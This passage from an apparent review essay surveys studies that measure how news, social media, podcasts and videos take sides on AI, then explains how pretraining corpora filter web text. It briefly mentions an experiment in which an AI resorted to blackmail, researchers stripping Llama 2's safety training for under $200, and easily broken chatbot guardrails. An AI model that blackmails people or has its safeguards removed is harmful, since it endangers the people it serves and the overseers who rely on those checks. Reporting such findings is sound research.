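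Existential risk was about as common as discrimination and about a quarter as common as economic harm. Comparing single topics understates skepticism relative to pessimism, because skeptics have many complaints while pessimists have one main fear. Economic harm, privacy, fundamental rights (which include intellectual property), discrimination and the environment add up to 317 summaries, or 30 percent, more than eight times the number for existential risk.

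GPT-4o then sorted the full set. In a test against the hand-sorted summaries, its average F-score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. It did better on existential risk, catching 36 of the 38 cases but wrongly adding about 12 others, so its count for that category is probably somewhat high. It did worst on summaries that described no harm, assigning all but about 5 of 97 to some category of harm. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, but the good result for that category suggests that the model relied on the label instead.

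By the model's count, existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles. This is twice its share of the hand-sorted summaries, but the two figures are not directly comparable because an article had about three summaries on average and counted as existential if any one of them did. Societal risks, mostly to jobs or from deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and the environment less often (0.7 against 2.4 percent).

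These percentages don't measure how much coverage is favorable, because the study looked only for harms. GPT-4o had found some effect, good or bad, in 32,439 articles. About half of those had no harm listed, and many of them may have reported only benefits, but Allaham and colleagues left benefits for later work. The share for existential risk also falls to 2.8 percent when the denominator includes every article they downloaded. That figure is still rough, because the keywords included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which bring in articles that have little to do with the argument over AI.

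*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, compared 31,252 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, again from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven broad types and did much better this time, with an average F-score of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted summaries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles, 37.3 percent of the American ones and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones.

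The American outlets also differed in how they wrote about the same type of harm. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-biased outlets. Going by the examples in the paper, right-biased outlets mostly complained that AI treats conservatives unfairly, or that Google's Gemini showed America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. All of these stories concern present harm from bias, so a count would include them all as skeptical, although their writers would probably disagree about what to fix.

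The study counts extinction as part of a broader type called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. Examples from right-biased outlets include AI annihilating humankind, and those from left-biased outlets include ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails. The 20 percent therefore includes both pessimism that AI will be too powerful and skepticism about whether it works well enough.

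### Benefits, costs and tone

*Disappointment or hype?* comes closer to measuring the balance of coverage, because it compares benefits with costs. Three graduate students read 208 articles about AI from The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post. The study appeared in 2026, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Benefits were more prominent in 46 percent of them and costs in 37 percent.

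That lead depends on the Journal, which supplied 100 of the articles. Benefits led there by 58 percent to 27, but costs led by 43 to 38 in the Times and by 50 to 29 in the Post. If each paper counted equally, benefits would lead by about 42 percent to 40. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, similarly found that the use of language that attributes a mind to chatbots varied more by outlet than by region.

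The choice of sources made an even larger difference. Of the articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those in which no one quoted had a stake. This supports Nielsen's view that industry sources make coverage more favorable, at least for these three papers.

The articles contained little hype. Claims that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions, and over half of the articles mentioned its technical limits. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Just before ChatGPT, these papers usually criticized AI for not working very well, which is a skeptical complaint.

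*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, covers a longer period. It analyzes 14,752 news and magazine articles from 14 American outlets. A program used one dictionary to score each article's emotional tone and another to compare its hopeful and fearful words about the future. Tone became slightly more negative, by 0.031 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely the articles' scores spread), while talk of the future shifted toward opportunity by 0.026 standard deviations a year. Over seven years, each change comes to about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is too small for most readers to notice.

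The two moved in opposite directions, which is possible because an article can have a negative tone and still include hopeful talk of the future. It might describe lawsuits, layoffs and a Senate hearing, then end with an executive's forecast of new medicines. Paluch had predicted that tone would become more positive, but reports that it didn't. The more hopeful talk of the future came mainly from centrist outlets.

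Paluch also found no clear overall change in the trend of tone when ChatGPT came out. This is compatible with the sharp rise in danger that Ryazanov and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. The thesis compared only the 30 days on either side of the launch, and averaging across outlets hid opposite changes. The trend became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones.

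The thesis has a serious gap as a measure of stance because it excludes opinion pieces, where a newspaper is most likely to print someone arguing that AI will kill everyone or that regulators should leave it alone. It also excludes articles without the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", such as those that mention only ChatGPT.

Any figure for negative coverage also needs a comparison, because a lot of news is negative. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to label the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, against 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. The paper also labeled 4,000 articles that had turned up in the search for AI but were about something else,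 and 41 percent of the North American ones were negative. The North American outlets therefore seem to have covered AI less negatively than other subjects.

Piper and Pearman also used the models to identify the moral of each story. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for tone. They conclude that most of the difference reflects how North American journalists write about things in general. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is flawed because the prompts printed in the paper are about how a story presents AI, and it isn't clear what an answer means for a story about something else. The list of cautionary morals is also broad, and includes "trust" and "responsibility", which a company might well use when announcing a product.

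Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and tone of news about generative AI, and cited a shift in coverage as a reason to look more closely at the stories people tell about it. They found that 46 percent of the coverage was negative, according to the Hertie School, which is a higher share than Piper and Pearman found for North America. That figure doesn't measure how much of the coverage followed each of their four narratives.

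The largest of these counts also found the most favorable coverage. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission and the European Parliament, covers 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. A program labeled each one positive, neutral or negative. Positive was the most common label throughout, and fewer than 30 percent of the articles were labeled negative. Monthly volume was below 1,000 articles in 2022, had grown twelvefold by June 2023, peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025.

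The headlines with those labels have little to do with the argument over AI. Many of the positive ones were about start-ups that had raised money or won awards, and the negative ones included stories about start-ups that had gone bankrupt or couldn't find investors. Those failures are bad news for AI, but reporting them is different from warning about AI.

The search terms also affected the results. Most were about generative AI, but the Greek list included the general phrase for artificial intelligence. That may be why a story about Greece using AI to find undeclared swimming pools is among the main topics for May 2023.

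Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also looked at sites that fact-checkers or the European Union's diplomatic service had identified as possible spreaders of false information. These sites were more alarmist than mainstream outlets, with talk of an AI "Apocalypse" and of machines replacing people. They supplied only 4,813 articles, about one for every 61 from mainstream outlets. Neutral articles were the most common on these sites too, and positive and negative ones were about equally frequent.

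### Where the three positions end up

In all of these studies, extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI. It accounts for 3.58 percent of the harms that Allaham and colleagues sorted by hand, and it was rare in the elite American newspapers before ChatGPT. This is evidence that doom doesn't dominate the news by volume, though a few such stories could still attract many readers. Coverage of AI also rose steeply after ChatGPT's launch in all the studies that track volume past November 2022.

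The counts differ on whether the coverage is favorable, probably because they used different outlets. A sample of three or four elite North American newspapers contains much more criticism than a worldwide collection full of business news. The worldwide collection may be closer to the mix of views on the open web, since it includes many more sites, but no one has checked that.

None of the studies gives the share of news coverage that takes each of the three positions. The table shows the most likely category for an opinion column arguing each position and for an ordinary story about a new product.

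| Study | Pessimistic column | Skeptical column | Accelerationist column | Product story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Danger | Danger | Often no danger | Often no danger |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Existential risk | Other harms | Not counted | Not counted |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | System safety and failures | Any of the seven types | Not counted | Not counted |
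| *Disappointment or hype?* | Cost | Cost | Benefit | Benefit |
| Paluch | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Scored for tone |
| Piper and Pearman | Negative, caution | Negative, caution | Positive, innovation | Positive, innovation |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |

Only the 27-country study clearly separates pessimists from skeptics, and it leaves out favorable articles. Every study that counts favorable articles puts a call to abolish AI regulation in the same category as the launch of a new phone. The news counts therefore provide less information about accelerationism than about pessimism or skepticism, because a large favorable share may include a great deal of accelerationist writing or almost none.

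Researchers could fill the gap without collecting new articles, because Piper and Pearman have released their dataset of 12,924 articles. A team could read a sample and record which of the three positions, if any, each article argues for. That would give the share of articles taking each position in 12 newspapers and broadcasters up to September 2024. It would not cover the fight over data centers or the reaction to Coxon's resignation, which both came in 2026, after the last article in any of these counts.

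## Counts of posts, essays and videos

News archives give researchers a defined body of articles to search. Social media has no such archive, so anyone counting posts or videos has to start from a list of accounts, a set of keywords or a single site. That choice strongly affects which position looks common. Twitter let academics download posts in bulk for a few years but stopped in 2023. Researchers have since relied on smaller and more unusual samples.

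### Five clusters on X

A software entrepreneur tried to sort the AI debate on X into camps, starting with about 50 accounts he picked by hand because he thought they were firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He looked at which accounts those followed, then at which accounts the new ones followed, and so on. He ranked them all by a score that gives more weight to followers who rank highly. He used a language model to review up to 1,000 posts from each account and check that the account discussed AI. He removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, because he thought such popular accounts add little information about a niche community.

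He collected 400,000 posts, none older than March 2023, from the top 740 or so accounts. A language model summarized each account's views on AI, and he grouped the summaries into five clusters. The last column of the table matches the clusters to the three positions.

| Cluster | What its members argue | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | AI could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe while development continues | Pessimistic, in part |
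| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so countries should agree to stop | Pessimistic |
| Frontier capability maximizers | More computing power and data will lead to human-level AI, and responsible developers should get there first | Accelerationist, in part |
| Open-source democratizers | Open models prevent monopolies, and governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology | Accelerationist, in part |
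| Paradigm skeptics | Language models won't lead to human-level AI, and they harm people now | Skeptical |

("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

The entrepreneur described the clusters without giving their sizes. People in two of the five clusters worry about catastrophe, but they could make up 10 or 80 percent of the accounts. The clusters are also groups of people rather than posts, so someone in the safety cluster might have written 20 posts about catastrophe and 480 about new models, job openings and conferences.

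Even if the map included sizes, it would describe only the circle around the 50 starting accounts. If 30 of them belonged to AI safety researchers, the people those researchers follow would rank highly and bring in the people they follow. An illustrator who posts every day about image generators copying her work would be missing, however large her audience, unless people already in the network followed her. The follower limit also removes famous people from every camp, including Elon Musk. The effect of the starting accounts could be tested by running the procedure twice more, once from 50 accounts chosen by an AI ethicist and once from 50 chosen by a founder of e/acc. If the three lists of 740 accounts largely matched, the choice of starting accounts would hardly matter.

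### What topic models can count

Anthis and colleagues collected their posts while Twitter's academic service still worked, so they didn't have to pick accounts by hand. They searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "robot" in posts by verified accounts from January 2018 to April 20, 2023. The search returned 1,391,195 posts averaging 24 words each, or about 33 million words in total. They used verified accounts because these more consistently belonged to real people and organizations. Models built on unverified accounts produced similar topics with more noise.

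Their program represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar ways got similar numbers. It then searched for a set of basic themes that could be combined to reproduce those numbers. Anthis and colleagues chose a name for each theme by looking at the words closest to it. In the Twitter posts, for example, the words closest to the Existential Risk theme were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

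These themes are topics, so texts that take opposite sides can contribute to the same theme. "AI will wipe us out" and "only a fool thinks AI will wipe us out" both contribute to Existential Risk. Some theme names could also mislead readers looking for the three positions. One theme from the news articles is called Acceleration, but one of its closest words is "postpandemic", which suggests stories about businesses adopting technology faster after COVID-19. Another news theme, X-risk Campaigns, includes both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", but many people who campaign against autonomous weapons worry about their military use rather than about superintelligence.

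The debate the study identifies over whether to slow AI down or speed it up is closer to the three positions, but the evidence for it comes mainly from 57 interviews with AI professionals (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023). Anthis and colleagues don't say how many interviewees took each side. They recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn events and didn't try to make the sample representative.

The interviews are more informative about people's reasons. Those who favored caution talked about racial bias, environmental costs and the power of big technology companies, which are skeptics' reasons. Many on the other side didn't want to discuss the question at all. One researcher said, "I think I already have my ethics covered." A software engineer said he switches off at words like "catastrophic". If people who want faster development often see nothing to argue about, they will write disproportionately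 few essays in favor of it, so the amount of accelerationist writing could understate how common the opinion is.

Anthis and colleagues also point out that a warning can backfire. Altman has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. An investor who reads that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation may remember only that it is coming. A pessimistic text may therefore inspire some accelerationist posts.

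The Twitter data ends a month after the FLI letter and before the statement on extinction, so it misses Andreessen's manifesto, the crisis at OpenAI and nearly all of the period in which e/acc was well known.

### Tone on Bluesky, Truth Social and Twitter

A collaborator of the entrepreneur who mapped X studied Bluesky and Truth Social, two smaller platforms with about two million daily users each, as stand-ins for the American left and right. He began with roughly 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, and kept those that discussed AI as a technology. He then used GPT-5 to identify the individual claims in 10,000 posts from each platform, about 34,000 claims in total, and label their tone toward AI.

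The result is unclear. The write-up reports that 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were "very negative", compared with 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader objected that, in the chart just above that sentence, 64 percent of Bluesky claims were somewhat negative and 15 percent were very negative. By the reader's account, very negative claims were more common on Truth Social.

The researcher agreed that this was worth pointing out. He called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", said it wasn't rigorous enough for hard conclusions and described the Truth Social data as poor. He didn't say which reading was correct. He was more confident that Bluesky had very little positive writing about AI, since even a manual search had found hardly any posts that clearly treated AI as a force for good.

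At least 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were negative if the text is right, and 79 percent if the reader is right. But as with the news counts, a negative claim could be skeptical, pessimistic or neither. GPT-5 also sometimes took jokes and sarcasm literally when it compared the platforms. A program can easily misread a post such as "Wonderful, another data center, just what this town needed."

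The results depend on which platform is sampled. A sample from Bluesky alone would suggest that almost nobody online likes AI, while one from Truth Social would show a wide spread of opinion. Opinion also varies by product. In 6.8 million tweets about generative AI in 14 languages, people tended to be positive about image generators and negative about chatbots. Tone worsened after Italy banned ChatGPT, although some of the anger may have been at the regulators.

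### Two kinds of worry on LessWrong

LessWrong is the forum where pessimistic writing is easiest to find. One count covers 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people want) from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It compares two kinds of worry within that community, so it can't show how common pessimism is elsewhere.

After reading a sample, the researchers distinguished "abstract" from "tangible" risk. Abstract posts are about future systems, such as a superintelligence whose plans would kill everyone as a side effect. Tangible posts are about what people can do with current models. In one example, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, which meant anyone who downloaded the model could do the same.

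The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each category and had a program measure how similar each post was to them in meaning. A post's score for a category was 70 percent its similarity to the closest example and 30 percent its average similarity to all 32. The program put each post in the category with the higher score. In a small test of 40 posts that three people had also sorted, the program matched their agreed answer 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people had matched one another before discussing the posts.

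Tangible posts rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent of the total after ChatGPT came out. The shift was smaller but in the same direction in more cautious calculations that gave less weight to doubtful cases. Abstract posts were the majority in both years.

People who wrote tangible posts were also worried about catastrophe, and most authors wrote both abstract and tangible posts, so this result does not show a move from pessimism to skepticism. The program also had no category for posts that were neither abstract nor tangible. It would have given an essay arguing that the whole danger is exaggerated one of those two labels, depending on the essay's vocabulary.

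The forum shows how a small group can produce a lot of text. The researchers initially collected 901 posts by 454 authors, along with 12,768 comments. Some posts ran to more than 20 pages. At 500 words a page, a post that long contains as much text as about 400 of the tweets that Anthis and colleagues collected.

### Essays by executives and investors

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) scores in detail 14 essays and book chapters from the AI industry. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people who run, fund or supply leading AI companies and found 32 eligible texts by them, each at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft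 AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

Pérez-Urbina marked individual sentences that expressed the doctrine or contradicted it, and noted how the authors responded to concerns about AI. Each mark is worth one or two points, depending on how central or forceful he considers the idea. He divides the points by the length of the text to get a rate per 1,000 words. The result is a total for the doctrine, *P*, and a total against it, *A*, from which he calculates two scores:

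- Adherence = *P* − *A*
- Balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, at two points each, and four that put efficiency first, at one point each. The total is 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words. Responses to concerns add 2, so *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 divided by 15, or about 0.33. Balance ranges from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5, for a text that gives both sides equal weight.

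The typical text was moderately in favor of the doctrine and fairly one-sided. Andreessen's two texts, *Why AI Will Save the World* and the manifesto, were extreme in both respects, and the manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns about technology. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were also one-sided, but strongly against the doctrine.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in the later of their two texts, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai went from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly in favor in 2025, and Khosla from neutral in 2017 to strongly in favor in 2024. This fits the AI Now Institute's observation that companies changed their language about regulation. But each comparison uses only two texts, and Pérez-Urbina warns that authors adapt to their audience. Pichai's first text, for example, was a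 newspaper article on why Google thought AI needed regulation, and his second was a company blog post for a summit about opportunity.

The adherence score also doesn't measure accelerationism. Only one of the twelve codes for the doctrine is about speed, and it covers the urge to introduce solutions quickly without enough scrutiny. Even a pessimist could score above zero. A text saying that AI may kill everyone and that only better technical safety research can prevent it would lose one point for admitting the risk and gain two for proposing a technical solution. Pérez-Urbina treats that combination as a warning sign. In 13 of the 14 texts, authors who acknowledged a risk then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favored technology.

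The sample is also limited to people with an interest in the industry, and it leaves out posts, interviews and podcasts. Musk is on the list of 19 but had published nothing long enough to qualify. The essays show how much executives differ, but not how much online writing makes the same arguments.

### What guests concluded on one podcast

Many of these people speak at greatest length on podcasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. Two language models extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI, and a third combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each labeled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on its topic. The study looks closely at three topics.

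| Topic | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 106 (51%) | 87 (42%) | 16 (8%) |
| Jobs | 36 (30%) | 66 (55%) | 18 (15%) |
| Human relationships | 29 (30%) | 36 (37%) | 33 (34%) |

Pessimists had a modest lead on existential risk. The topic came up in 11 percent of all conclusions, and 5.5 percent of all conclusions were pessimistic about it. That is a larger share than anyone has found in general news coverage, but the show's host chooses the guests, many of whom build or study AI.

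The 87 optimistic conclusions come from skeptics, accelerationists and people who belong to neither group. The most common optimistic argument about existential risk, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Skeptics say the same, and someone who believes it might still want strict rules on hiring software or facial recognition.

Koçak and colleagues also tested whether optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs were incompatible, compared with only 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on relationships. For example, one guest may expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys, while another worries about the people whose jobs disappear. A count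 of tone would put them on opposite sides, although each may agree with everything the other said.

Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises per conclusion, compared with 5.47 for optimists. If the same is true of writing, counting words would show slightly more pessimism than counting conclusions, but the difference of about 7 percent is too small to change the results much.

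### A census of YouTube and TikTok

*Memes > Doom* is the broadest count of videos, covering about 25,000 from YouTube and TikTok in 2026 with more than two billion views in total. The researchers transcribed the videos and had language models sort them in several passes, and used hand-checked samples to decide how strict the sorting should be. They call the positive side "adopters" and the negative side "resisters", because many of the positive videos only show someone using AI. Adopters outnumbered resisters by roughly three to one.

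The table gives the main topics on each side. The researchers weighted these shares by views, so a video with a million views counts as much as 100 videos with 10,000 each.

| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Lost jobs | 13% |
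| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

Among resisters, skepticism is far more common than pessimism. The five categories other than existential risk add up to 73 percent, about nine times the share for existential risk. Some of the deepfake videos give practical advice and take no position, such as one that teaches viewers a "3-finger test" for spotting scammers. Even without the deepfake category, the ratio is almost seven to one.

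The existential-risk category is rather loose, including interviews with Hinton but also a video about Anthropic's Mythos model getting into the wrong hands and one warning that AI "can be very demonic". On the other hand, the listed topics cover only 81 percent of the resisters' views, and some of the rest could be pessimistic. Even if all the rest were, pessimism would make up 27 percent of the resisters' views.

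The low figure for data centers is surprising because polls that year found that most Americans opposed having one nearby. One reason may be that people complain about different things online than they do to pollsters. Artists also have an organized community on TikTok, with hashtags such as #stopAIart and campaigns to get AI-generated videos taken down.

If the three-to-one ratio and the topic shares have the same base, resisters account for 25 percent of the total. Existential risk makes up 8 percent of that share, or 2 percent of the total, and the skeptical categories make up about 18 percent of the total. Memes are 43 percent of the adopters' 75 percent, or 32 percent of the total. Without memes, adopters fall to 43 percent of the original total, and the ratio of adopters to resisters drops from 3 to about 1.7.

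*Memes > Doom* describes the ratio as a comparison of numbers of videos, while the topic shares count views, so the two may not have the same basis. Suppose that memes were only 20 percent of the adopters' videos but got 43 percent of their views, because the average meme had about three times as many views as the average video on other topics. Removing the memes would then leave a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The 2 percent figure for existential risk could be too high or too low for the same reason.

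The case for removing memes came from a reader who objected that the census mixes form with content. Using AI to make a dancing panda is different from having a favorable opinion of AI, and the reader wanted the two measured separately. The objection is right for a count of stance, and it applies to more than memes. A guide to finding a job with ChatGPT or a clip of an AI-generated trap in the video game Minecraft doesn't argue for anything either. Removing careers and creative tools as well leaves adopters with about 13 percent of the original total, and resisters lead by almost two to one. That comparison is unfair to adopters, since some of the resisters' videos also make no argument, but it shows how much of the adopters' original lead comes from people using AI without defending it.

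The census has no category for accelerationists and contains little evidence of them. The researchers say most adopter content shows people absorbing AI into their lives "rather than explicitly making the case for it", and contrast it with the grand predictions of AI companies and e/acc. Scientific breakthroughs, the topic closest to those predictions, got 1 percent of the views of adopter content.

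Another reader pointed out that a view isn't an endorsement. A video with two million views and a comment section full of people calling it "AI slop" counts the same as one that viewers loved. The reader suspected that the ratio measures what creators have an incentive to make rather than what the public thinks. This is a serious problem for using the census to study public opinion. It matters less for measuring volume, but a measure of volume shouldn't weight topics by views anyway.

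A more basic problem is that the researchers searched for videos using "keywords related to positive or negative AI sentiment", so tone helped decide which videos entered a sample used to measure tone. If the positive keywords returned 18,000 videos and the negative ones 6,000, the ratio would be three to one before a model had sorted any of them. The search was also less likely to find neutral videos, so the census can't measure what share of all AI videos takes a side. A search for "AI" and the names of popular products, followed by the same sorting, would avoid both problems.

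A few popular videos could also change the result for existential risk. If the ratio holds for views, existential risk accounts for 2 percent of two billion, or about 40 million. The retitled video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment alone reached 10 million, and Coxon's post on X had more than 100 million, although the platforms don't count views the same way. A keyword search that missed two or three items that popular would seriously understate how many people see such warnings.

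Counting words might change the balance again. A video of a dancing panda may contain no speech, while an hour-long interview with Hinton, at 150 words a minute, contains about 9,000 words. The researchers had already transcribed the videos, so they could count the words on each topic. That would be a better guide to how much text each side produces than the number of viewers.

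## Which web text reaches the training set

Most web pages never reach a language model, so the mix of views online can differ from the mix a model learns from. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to build the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), only 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80, contributed text to the final mix. The selection rules don't depend on a writer's view of AI, but they treat forum essays, product pages and posts on X very differently, and pessimists, skeptics and accelerationists don't write equal amounts of each.

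### From web page to training text

The process starts with Common Crawl, which copies a large number of public web pages about once a month and publishes each set as a snapshot. Corpus builders choose which snapshots to use, and the date of the latest one limits how much of the argument about AI the corpus can contain. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the DCLM corpus, which uses everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. *Dolma* (2024) documents the Allen Institute's first corpus, whose web pages end a few weeks later. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses 96 snapshots that run into early 2024, and the corpus for Olmo 3 stops at the end of that year.

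| Corpus | Web pages end | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | End of 2022 | Years of pessimists' forum posts, e/acc's first months, ChatGPT's first month |
| Dolma, first version | Early 2023 | Much the same |
| FineWeb | Early 2024 | Also the 2023 open letters, Andreessen's manifesto and the crisis at OpenAI |
| Olmo 3 corpus | End of 2024 | Also Leike's resignation post and reactions to it |

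Using a blocklist to count the AI text in DCLM measures the debate before most accelerationist essays were written. All four corpora end before the data-center fights and Coxon's resignation in 2026.

Next, a program extracts the text of each page and discards the menus, banners and code around it. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus. Li and colleagues trained models on this text and on the output of two stricter extraction programs. The models scored 20.7 on a set of 22 tasks with Common Crawl's text, and 24.1 and 24.5 with the stricter programs. Stricter extraction should remove much of the advertising for AI products that surrounds other content.

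Extraction also can't recover speech that nobody has written down. A crawler that saves a video's page may get little more than a title and a description, however many people watch the video. E/acc's live audio discussions left no text unless somebody transcribed them.

Builders of English corpora then drop pages in other languages, so writing about AI in German or Chinese is excluded, whatever view it takes. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) removed 50.8 percent of its remaining documents at this step.

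Simple rules then remove text that looks like junk. The best-known ones come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on DeepMind's model Gopher. DeepMind dropped every document with fewer than 50 words, more than 100,000 words, or more than one hash sign for every ten words. Penedo and colleagues adopted these rules, and *FLUX* (2026) still applied the 50-word minimum.

The Twitter posts that Anthis and colleagues collected averaged 24 words. A page containing only one post of that length would fail the Gopher rule on length, and if the post had three hashtags, the page would also fail the rule on hash symbols. *AboutMe* (2024) applied the Gopher rules to websites' "about" pages and found that the rules on length and repetition generally removed more pages than the others.

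Short posts can still reach the training set as part of longer pages. A page that shows a whole thread may meet the minimum length, although some dataset builders would remove lines such as "3 likes", under a rule listed in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). News articles also quote posts, so much of the early e/acc discussion in open corpora may be quotations that journalists selected, sometimes to criticize the movement.

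Penedo and colleagues added three rules of their own. They removed pages on which no more than 12 percent of lines end in punctuation, at least 10 percent of characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67 percent of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules cut about 22 percent of the tokens. A product page made up of slogans, prices and buttons could easily fail them, while an essay would usually pass whether it predicts extinction or dismisses the idea. They also removed any page with a curly bracket, which is common in code and therefore in programming tutorials about AI. These rules probably remove a larger proportion of neutral pages than of pages that argue a position, so pessimistic, skeptical and accelerationist writing could each make up more of what remains.

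### Ranking, copying and repeating

Many builders then use a classifier to rank the remaining pages, and vocabulary starts to matter at this step. Li and colleagues trained theirs on roughly 200,000 good examples and as many ordinary web pages. The good examples were requests paired with answers, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept only the top-scoring 10 percent of documents. A patient explanation of how chatbots work resembles the good examples more than a manifesto or an angry column does. Many pessimistic forum essays are also explanatory and might score well, but Li and colleagues didn't compare pessimistic, skeptical and accelerationist writing.

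Penedo and colleagues selected pages for educational value instead when they built a smaller corpus called FineWeb-Edu. They had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller program to imitate its ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

The selected pages contained more about education, history, culture and politics, and less about business, finance, law and entertainment. The selection probably reduces the share of stories about start-up funding, which made up many of the positive articles in the European Commission's news count, and may increase the share of skeptical articles about AI in schools. A model trained on FineWeb was generally better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and a set of tweets, which suggests that the educational filter removes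 a lot of informal argument.

Builders also remove duplicates, at a stage that varies by pipeline. Press releases and news agency stories often appear on many sites. Penedo and colleagues looked for documents at least 75 percent alike and kept one from each group, so hundreds of reprints of a company announcement could be reduced to one.

FineWeb removes duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots, so a page saved in 40 snapshots can appear in it 40 times. When its developers tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, as much as 90 percent of the text in the oldest ones disappeared. In a 2013 snapshot they examined, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed.

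Keeping copies of the same page from different snapshots favors older writing. A LessWrong essay from 2012 has had more than a decade to accumulate copies, while Andreessen's manifesto, published in October 2023, can appear only in the last few snapshots. For Olmo 3, however, the Allen Institute's staff removed copies across snapshots, cutting 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so older pages don't have that advantage there.

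The last decision is how often each source appears in training. For Olmo 3, the developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and used the models' test results to choose the proportions. Science, technology and software made up a much larger share of the chosen mixture than of the web.

Within each topic, the staff repeated the best pages. In one example from their report, the bottom 40 percent are left out and the top 5 percent appear seven times, so a 2,000-token essay in the top group supplies 14,000 tokens. A technical essay on how an AI system might deceive its makers would probably count as science or technology, while a column about illustrators losing work might not. The staff collected academic papers separately. These supplied another 13.6 percent of the tokens and could include work by both AI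 ethicists and people who study catastrophic risk.

### Who can collect the writing

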